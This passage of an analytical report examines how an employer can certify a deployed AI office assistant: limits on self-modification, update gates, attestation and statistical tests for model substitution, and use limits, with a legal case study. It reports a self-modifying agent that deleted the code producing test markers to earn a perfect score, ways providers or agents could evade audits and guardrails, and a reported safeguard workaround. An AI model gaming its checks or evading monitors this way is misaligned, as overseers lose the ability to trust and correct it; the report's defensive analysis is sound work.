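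Even a working Gödel machine would not necessarily stay below a capability ceiling. If its goal were to write better letters, it would accept a provable improvement in drafting that also made it better at hacking. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Self-Harness replace proof with test scores, but their gates are also designed to accept improvements. The employer needs a gate that can reject a change because it makes the assistant too capable.

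### What the available controls miss

#### Read-only weights and erased memory

The strictest practical control is to prevent self-modification altogether. The developer stores the weights and harness where the running assistant can't write to them, and erases the assistant's memory after each session. Every session then starts from the configuration the testers examined.

Clearing the assistant's memory between sessions does not remove anything it has saved elsewhere. If it writes notes into a document and an employee opens that document next week, the notes return to its prompt. A session that stays open for a month also gives it a month's memory. Staff also have to explain their preferences again in each new session.

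*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company proposal for governing robots that has not been peer reviewed, accepts more change than this. It limits autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how a robot learns. Frozen robots and robots whose updates pass a gate can reach level 4, while those that learn on site can reach only level 3. Robots that learn from a whole fleet are limited to level 2 unless each site controls the updates. Treating frozen and gated systems alike makes sense only if the gate is reliable.

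#### Updates released only after a test

A gate needs new test tasks for every update, because a system that keeps receiving scores on the same tasks can adapt to them. Wei and colleagues work out how many it needs. Suppose testers plan T rounds, with up to K candidate updates in each, and compare the old and new versions on m fresh, randomly chosen tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every comparison will satisfy

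true change ≤ measured change + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

Wei and colleagues use the formula to check that an update doesn't increase errors, but it can also be used to check for a rise in a hacking score. With one update a month for 24 months, 300 fresh tasks each time and 95% confidence, the added margin is about 20 percentage points, as large as the ceiling in the example. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 5,000 fresh tasks per update. The formula uses the worst case for how much results vary, so a more precise calculation could need fewer tasks if the two versions agree on most of them. Even so, the example's 300 tasks are probably too few when updates are frequent.

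Small permitted changes also add up. If each of 24 updates may raise the hacking score by one percentage point, an assistant that started at 8% could reach 32% without failing the gate. Testers should therefore compare every update with the version they originally approved. They also need to test updates together, because two changes that are acceptable separately may exceed the limit in combination.

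A self-modifying system can also defeat the measurements used to evaluate it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop a model from falsely claiming to have run tools. Their scoring software detected false claims by looking for special markers in the model's text. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and the false claims continued. The researchers had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when the functions were visible.

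Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent can't reach. Protecting the script alone would not have prevented this case, because the agent changed the evidence that the script relied on. The gate has to collect its own record of what the system did.

If a bad update gets through, the developer can restore the previous version, but Wei and colleagues point out that this doesn't undo what the system has already done. For example, an employer can't recall a letter from the system after someone has read it.

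#### Credentials that any change cancels

The employer can also tie the assistant's access to the configuration that the testers approved. The developer computes a digest of the approved weights, harness, instructions and tool list. The employer then issues a credential (a digital pass that lets software open files or use other systems) that is valid only for that digest. Whenever the assistant tries to open a file, the employer's system checks the current digest and refuses access if it differs from the approved one.

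Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, support checking permission every time an agent uses a tool instead of granting broad access at the start. They also point out that controls may approve each action separately without limiting their combined effect. For example, an assistant with permission to open any one staff file could still assemble a profile of the whole staff.

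The digest also has to come from something the assistant can't influence, such as hardware attestation. It detects changes only in the parts of the system it includes. Including memory would cancel the credential whenever the assistant saved a note, but leaving it out would let memory change unnoticed. The credential controls access to files and tools, so it doesn't stop the assistant from explaining an attack in the chat.

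Correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions would cancel the credential, just as replacing the model would. If credentials need renewing often, administrators will be tempted to renew them automatically, and the control will stop working. The control works best for a system that rarely changes.

Fixing an agent's configuration is not enough to keep it within its task. For example, an assistant asked to draft a letter could open an unrelated salary file even if its digest has never changed.

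### The certificate's line on self-modification

An assistant for drafting and summarising has little need to improve itself, so the developer can rule out self-modification and use the other controls for updates that people make. The sixth line reads:

> 6. The assistant will run from read-only copies of its weights and harness. It will not train itself, change its standing instructions or store skills. The developer will erase its memory at the end of each session, and at least once a day. Before releasing an update under line 3, the developer will also test it on fresh tasks and compare it with the version tested on 1 December 2026. If the digest of the assistant's weights, harness, instructions and tool list changes, the assistant will lose access to the employer's files until the developer has completed the tests and the employer has issued a new credential.

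Staff who want the assistant to follow a house style will have to attach the style guide each time. That is a nuisance, but the employer can read a style guide and see who changed it, which is harder with thousands of separate memories.

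## Proving that the certified model is the one running

The first six lines of the certificate forbid the developer to change the assistant's weights or harness without notice, but the employer can't see either of them. Arms-control experts face the same difficulty with autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer pointed out in 2017 that a weapon's owner can change its software after an inspector has examined it. The developer in the example could likewise load different weights on 2 December 2026, the day after the test, and staff might not notice.

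Such a change can be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, even though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An honest developer therefore also has reason to want a check.

The employer can test the service repeatedly from outside or ask for hardware that reports what it is running. Outside tests need little or no help from the developer but give only statistical evidence. Hardware can identify the exact weights, but the developer has to install it and the employer has to trust its manufacturer.

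### Testing from outside

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that the model has changed. A tester has to compare how often the model gives each kind of answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. They compare answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model or, if the weights are secret, from the same service at an earlier date.

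In the version that worked best, the tester sends about 25 prompts and collects roughly ten answers to each. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester measures similarity by counting the positions where both have the same token. The distance between the two sets is then

distance = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

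If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set, and the distance is close to zero. If answers match at 24% of positions within each set but 18% between sets, the distance is 0.24 + 0.24 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.12. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large. If fewer than 5% do, the tester concludes that the models differ.

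In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included hidden watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test could also detect that a model had been fine-tuned on computer code from its answers about Wikipedia articles. That helps the employer, which wouldn't know the subject of a secret update.

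Gao and colleagues then tested commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of the 31 endpoints they examined (addresses where a provider serves a particular model), 11 gave significantly different answers from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. The results don't show why the endpoints differed, and only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that could alter answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers that passed every test, but the paper states that he did the work in his Stanford role and that no provider saw the results before publication.

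#### Providers that recognise a test

A dishonest provider could send an auditor's requests to the approved model and everyone else's to a cheaper one if the auditor's requests don't look like ordinary use, as with ten identical requests to continue a Wikipedia paragraph. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) try to make this harder by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT.

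For each prompt, the tester also generates 100 answers on a trusted copy of the model. The copy scores every answer by how predictable its words are, and the tester finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts about ten of the service's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 25 fall in the least predictable tenth, the service is probably running something else.

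Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that swap the model for only a share of requests. Averaged over all possible shares, their rank-based test detected a 4-bit quantised version of Google's Gemma 2 9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for Gao's test. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit version, which is closer to the original. Both tests were much better at detecting a hidden instruction to ignore safety rules, which Zhu's test found in 86–90% of cases.

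The employer can't run this test itself, because scoring the answers requires a copy of the approved weights. A tester could run it if the developer gave the tester lasting access to a copy, but line 4 provides access only during a capability test. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried their method against a provider that knows how it works.

#### Probabilities behind a single token

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which give a tester far more information than the chosen token alone. If the probability of one token falls from 60% to 58%, a tester who sees only the chosen tokens needs thousands of answers to notice, but one who sees the probabilities may need only a handful.

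Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to make monitoring very cheap:

1. The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of these.
2. The tester repeats the request, for example ten times, because the numbers fluctuate slightly with the other requests that the service is processing.
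3. Some time later, the tester collects another ten responses.
4. The tester averages each token's log probability within each group of ten and compares the two groups.

The comparison uses the statistic

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|,

where āᵢ is the average log probability of token i and n is the number of different tokens in the responses. Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 before, and −0.55, −1.30 and −3.10 after. The differences are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.10, so S is 0.15. The tester then shuffles the 20 responses between the two groups many times, as in Gao's test, to see how often chance produces a value that large.

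To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Across all the alterations, a changed model got a higher value of S than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. The equivalent figure was 87.8% for a comparison based on algebra questions and 67.0% for Gao's test. At GPT-4.1's prices, collecting one response per prompt every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Gao's test.

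The method was much less sensitive to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One step of it moved the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. This kind of secret update is therefore the hardest to detect, and it also takes the least compute.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 involved new weights.

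Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent directly to OpenAI.

#### Services that hide their probabilities

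The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes in services that return only text. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. If two tokens are almost exactly tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the output still varies between requests. The researchers call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

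To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one output. The tester then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs. Every later check collects only three responses to each of these inputs.

One border input would not be enough, because if the tie is even and nothing has changed, all three responses will still be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. If the five inputs behave independently, the chance that all five will do so is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. B3IT uses a related rule that averages the differences over the five inputs.

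Checking every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to check 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. B3IT could not work on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester never saw the first token. The developer in the example could make the method unusable by hiding its model's reasoning too.

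Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, detect changes in a deployed model's behavior from its ordinary answers to a fixed set of prompts. They are particularly concerned about agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, because a small difference in an early step can lead to a very different result. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the answers have moved since the first fingerprint. Four of the five kinds of change tested set off an alarm at the next fingerprint. The fifth, a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

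| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Changes it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers, and a reference copy or earlier answers | About 250 | Slight quantisation |
| Rank-based test | Answers, and a copy of the approved weights | 100 | Slight quantisation |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | About 10, very short | Fine-tuning of a few added weights |
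| B3IT | Temperature zero and a visible first token | 15, very short | Any change, if reasoning is hidden |
| Behavioural fingerprints | Answers | 800, short | Small changes, for many rounds |

These methods can detect a substitution only if it affects the tester's own requests. If the developer sent 1% of all requests to a second model, only two or three of the 250 answers in Gao's test would come from it. The tester's requests should also go through the same connection as everyone else's, because a separate one for testers might lead to the approved weights while the staff assistant used others. But an office assistant is unlikely to reveal log probabilities or let users set the temperature, so the employer could probably use only model equality testing and behavioural fingerprints.

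### What an alarm means

Frequent tests produce false alarms even if each test is very accurate. A year has 8,760 hours, so an hourly test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about nine false alarms a year. Log-probability tracking found less than one suspected change per endpoint per year. If that is the true rate, about nine in ten alarms would be false, and whoever has to investigate them would probably soon stop.

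A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but needs more data. Keeping the chance of any false alarm over 24 months below 5% would require each of the 17,520 hourly tests to have a false alarm rate of at most about 1 in 350,000. With ten responses in each group, there are only 184,756 ways to split the 20 responses, so a test that shuffles them between the groups can't meet that threshold. The tester would have to collect more responses or test less often.

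Another solution is to check whether the difference persists. In the B3IT trial, the researchers counted a change only if the endpoint had been stable for at least four days and then stayed different for at least four more. This rule excludes most chance results, but it misses a substitution that lasts only an afternoon.

Leshin and colleagues combine evidence from successive checks using e-values, which are scores that average no more than 1 as long as nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the tester multiplies the scores together. If nothing has changed, and each score still averages no more than 1 whatever the earlier scores were, the product has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however many checks the tester makes. That condition on the average is hard to guarantee when every check compares against the same first fingerprint, because an unusual first sample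 affects all the later comparisons.

Better statistics can't prevent alarms about real but harmless changes. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that Gao's test always rejected one company's version of a Mistral model, while Zhu's test rejected it only 19% of the time. The company's software left out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, Gao's test rejected the model 21% of the time.

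With some providers, alarms may be too frequent to be useful. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer.

An alarm therefore can't prove a breach of the certificate. It shows that the answers have changed, but a new server and a model that is better at hacking can both cause that. The employer should ask for an explanation and be able to demand a new capability test. If every alarm counted as a breach, the developer would be penalized for replacing a broken machine.

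### Hardware that identifies the model

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign an attestation of what the enclave is running, using a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

An attestation identifies software and weights by their hashes (called digests in line 6). Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

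Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to link a test result to the model that people later use:

1. The enclave starts from published software, and the hardware records a hash of it. The enclave also creates an encryption key.
2. The hardware signs an attestation containing the software's hash and the public half of the key. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with one calculated from the published software.
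3. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them in. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither party sees the other's secrets.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score.
5. When someone uses the model later, an enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the weights, the prompt and the score.

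Checking the model every time someone uses it addresses Altmann and Sauer's objection. This method suits a hosted assistant better than a weapon, because the employer receives every answer and can reject any that lacks a valid signature, while a weapon gives a rival state nothing to check before an attack.

The fourth step matters as much as the fifth. If the testers examine a model on an ordinary server and rely on the developer for its hash, the developer could give them the hash of a different model. Every later attestation would then match that hash without showing that the tested model is the one running. The testers therefore have to run the test in an enclave or calculate the hash themselves from the weights they tested.

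#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with a version of Llama 3.1 8B. According to their price table, processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor (CPU) without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the kind of hardware that normally runs language models. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio of the CPU cost to the GPU cost.

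The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, so a 500-token letter would take four and a half minutes. It was slow mostly because it ran on a CPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a suitable GPU would reduce the overhead to about fivefold, but they didn't build one. They also noted in 2025 that GPU enclaves could not combine several chips, which large models require.

The researchers quantised the model to 4 bits so that it would fit in the enclave. The quantised model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on a GPU. Their design lets a developer audit the smaller version and present the result as an approximation for the full one. This is a problem when certifying a capability ceiling, because the full model may be more capable than the one that passed. The testers in the example should examine the exact version that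 staff will use.

Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker. Schnabl and colleagues cite several attacks on enclaves, including some that read or manipulate protected memory. Because an attestation also covers the computer's basic software, a customer can reject versions with known weaknesses, but not versions whose weaknesses nobody has reported yet. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each customer choose which maker to trust, but a weakness in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights.

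#### Receipts for individual answers

Customers could check attestations more easily if every provider used the same format. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format. Its sole author, who works at the company Cyntrisec, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The July version expires in January 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

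An AIR receipt covers one request. It contains the time, a link to the hardware's attestation, and hashes of the model, the request and the answer. The customer can include a random number in the request and check that it comes back in the receipt, so that the provider can't reuse an old receipt.

Tsyrulnikov describes several limits on what a receipt proves. The software in the enclave reports the model's hash, but the hash alone doesn't show that the software loaded those weights. The customer has to examine the software to confirm that it did. Hashes of a request and an answer don't show that the model produced the answer either. The hardware typically makes its attestation when the software starts, which may be long before the request. If a GPU does the calculations, the receipt covers only the CPU, so the customer needs separate evidence about the GPU.

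#### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same technique to a guardrail, software that checks an agent's messages and actions and blocks unsafe ones. The developer puts a publicly available guardrail in an enclave and loads its own agent afterwards. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the guardrail, and users get a signed statement that the guardrail ran. The developer can keep the agent's design secret because the hardware doesn't measure it.

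In the researchers' trials, users could detect every attempt to alter the guardrail, the attestation or the answer. The enclave increased response times by 34% on average. It needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, which is 18.5 times as much as the small one that would have been enough without it, but under $5 a day.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One of their guardrails caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a test. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can keep testing against it until the agent gets past it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. The prototype also sent its requests to GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's servers, so the proof identified the guardrail but not the model weights behind the agent. A similar proof for the employer's assistant would show that its harness was unchanged, but not which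 model was answering.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The customer doesn't need to trust a hardware maker, because the proof depends only on mathematics. Generating the proof takes much longer than generating the answer, though this has improved. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition network. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) write that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needs several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. They also mention TOPLOC, which greatly reduces the extra work by using hashes that stay similar when two calculations are similar. All of these methods require the provider's cooperation.

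The employer doesn't need a proof of every answer, which would add a wait of several minutes each time and make an office assistant useless. It could choose answers at random after receiving them and ask the developer to prove that the approved model produced them. The developer would have to record a hash of the approved weights beforehand. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of answers, 300 random checks would expose this with about 95% probability. At five minutes each, the proofs would take 25 hours of computing, and presumably longer for a much larger model.

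### What the right hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the deployed weights are the ones the testers examined, but not that the testers found every dangerous ability. If they missed one, the deployed model will have it too and still pass every attestation. Repeating the same outside tests won't reveal it either, because the model will keep giving the same answers.

Attestation also covers only what is inside the enclave. If the IT department installed the program that runs scripts from the shared folder, no hash would change. The employer can see such changes in its own systems, but not in an outside service that the assistant uses. If a supplier's search tool runs outside the enclave, the supplier can replace it without affecting the attestation. The developer should therefore put as many of the assistant's tools as possible inside the enclave and list the rest.

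### The certificate's line on identity

The seventh line combines attestation with outside tests:

> 7. The developer will run the assistant's model and harness in enclaves that include any GPUs doing the calculations. The employer's software will accept an answer only if a signed receipt shows the digests recorded during the latest capability test. Every day, a tester chosen by the employer will send a fixed set of prompts through ordinary staff accounts. If the answers differ from the original answers for four days in a row, the developer will explain the difference in writing within five business days and repeat the capability test if the employer asks.

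The receipts would stop an unapproved model from answering, and the daily prompts are a second check in case someone can forge them. Line 5 limits each person to 500,000 tokens. With 800 prompts a day, that allows 625 tokens per prompt, including the assistant's standing instructions, so the tester will probably need several accounts.

If the developer has no enclaves that can hold a model of this size, it should remove the first two sentences before signing. The employer would still have the daily prompts, but it would learn of a substitution only after several days, and might never learn of one that affected few requests. The access control in line 6 would also be weaker, because the digest it checks would come from the developer instead of the hardware.

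## Keeping the permitted uses fixed

A signed receipt under line 7 shows which model answered a request, but not why someone made it. The second line of the certificate is a promise that people will use the assistant for drafting and summarising, and never for ranking staff. A manager could break that promise even if every control described so far worked perfectly.

### Why the system may be unable to tell

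Suppose a manager attaches twenty appraisals and asks for a table of each person's strengths and weaknesses. She may be preparing for feedback meetings, which is summarising. Or she may have to cut four jobs and want to see who looks weakest, which is ranking. The request, the files and the answer are the same in both cases. Only her use of the table differs, and neither the model nor the harness can detect that.

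Refusing requests that contain the word "rank" would stop only a careless manager. A more careful one could request a separate summary of each of twenty people, with a mark out of ten for reliability, and sort the marks in a spreadsheet, so that no single request compared two people.

Evidence for a claim about use therefore has to come from the workplace, for example from records of who opened which files and which staffing decisions followed.

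### Function creep and purpose limitation

Uses can also drift without anyone deciding to break a rule. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines this drift as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step looks like a small extension, but the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and people could reasonably have objected if they had noticed.

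In the example, managers might begin by using the assistant to shorten their own appraisal drafts. A few months later the personnel department asks for a summary of every appraisal in one division. Then it asks for the same headings in each summary, so that they are easier to compare. By the second year a director is using those summaries to choose whom to promote. The employer has started ranking staff with the assistant, but nobody could identify when it decided to.

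According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, function creep is normal for algorithmic systems, though people treat it as an exception, because taking on new functions is one of their core features. This seems right for a general-purpose assistant, which could already rank staff on the day it was deployed. A certificate should therefore provide for regular checks on use, not just checks after a complaint.

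Data-protection law has a rule against this kind of drift, called purpose limitation. According to PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation* guidelines, personal data may be used only for the purposes for which it was collected, or for compatible ones. Appraisals are personal data, so where the rule applies, an employer that collected them to give feedback might not be allowed to use them to select people for redundancy, even if the certificate permits it.

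However, the rule covers personal data but not the models that developers train on it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, point out that anyone can reuse a model trained on anonymised data, for instance to screen job applicants. Their project page imagines researchers who train a model to detect depression from the voices of volunteer patients. The patients agreed to help medicine, but an employer could use the same model on applicants. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers personnel departments software for recognising depressed applicants by voice.

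Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) propose purpose limitation for models in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*. A model's makers would have to state its purposes in advance, and those purposes would have to be compatible with the ones for which the training data was collected. The limits would last for the model's whole life.

This suits a depression detector better than an office assistant. A general-purpose model has no narrow original purpose, so a statement of its purposes would either be broad enough to allow ranking or rule out much of what customers want. For such a model, it makes more sense to fix the purpose of each deployment, as the example certificate does. Enforcement is also a problem. In a later version of the paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier write that purpose limitation is often impossible to enforce for powerful AI models. Extending the rule to models would help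 only if someone could see how people use them.

### When the developer changes its own rules

Most developers publish a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and they can rewrite it whenever they like. OpenAI and Google have both removed restrictions without needing their customers' consent. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name until January 2024, when the company removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Google's AI principles had since 2018 included a list of applications the company promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but it deleted the list in February 2025.

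Loosening or tightening the permitted uses could affect the employer. If the developer began to allow "talent analytics", staff would lose a protection they may have relied on. If it banned all personnel work, managers could no longer use the system to summarise appraisals. The certificate should therefore contain the full text of the permitted uses, rather than a link to a page that the developer can edit.

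### When the customer rejects the limits

A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department shows what can happen when a powerful customer wants a use limit removed. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

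In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous operations reliably and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position was that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over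 lawful uses.

That argument is strongest against a supplier that can act on its objections. A department memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. But according to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or read the department's prompts. To change a model, it had to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access.

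The department also objected to how exceptions would work. One of its officials said that Anthropic's leaders had told him, at a meeting in December 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. If that is true, the worry about uncertainty had some basis, because a commander can't plan an operation without knowing whether the company will grant an exception. A clause that settles exceptions in advance would avoid this problem.

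On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

#### Two rulings

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

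On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive was irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" to cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. The article adds that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary features, such as a supplier's ability to push software updates.

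The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

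For now, a developer that sells to US federal agencies may never learn of a breach if a use limit exists only in the contract. But if the developer trains the limit into the model, a department that dislikes it may have grounds to exclude the product. The employer in the example wants the limit, so it has no reason to object to controls in the software.

#### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes the company's own agreement with the department, which may use the models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase that Anthropic had refused. But the models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI operates, including classifiers that sort requests or answers into allowed and suspicious. OpenAI says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department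 of War* (2026) reports that the agreement bars domestic surveillance of US persons and requires a separate contract for intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency.

In theory, OpenAI can see more of its customer's behavior than Anthropic could, but it is less clear how much it can verify. A classifier may detect a request to find patterns in a set of phone records but not be able to determine whose records they are or why an analyst wants the answer. The California court's order cites a press report of an internal memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater". This is weak evidence because he runs a competitor and had just lost the department's business.

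According to the contract text that OpenAI published, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If only department policy required human control in some situation, the department could widen the permitted uses by changing that policy, without amending this clause. The phrase "all lawful purposes" has the same problem, since a new statute can make more purposes lawful. A use claim that refers to outside rules should therefore give the date of the version that applies.

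### When the government cuts off access

A government can also end a permitted use against the wishes of both developer and customer. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national-security reasons.

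The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said the method was "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Someone defending a program might make that request every day, but an attacker could make it too, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same and that perfect resistance to such methods is probably impossible at present. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*).

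No developer can promise that this won't happen to its model, but a developer can decide in advance what the assistant will do if it happens. The National Law Review advises companies to check their routing and fallback settings, which may send requests to a different model from the one they expect. An automatic fallback would keep the employer's assistant working, but with a model that nobody had tested against the 20% ceiling. Lines 3 and 7 prevent that fallback, so the assistant would stop answering instead. Such an interruption could last nearly three weeks, so the employer needs another way to get letters written during that time.

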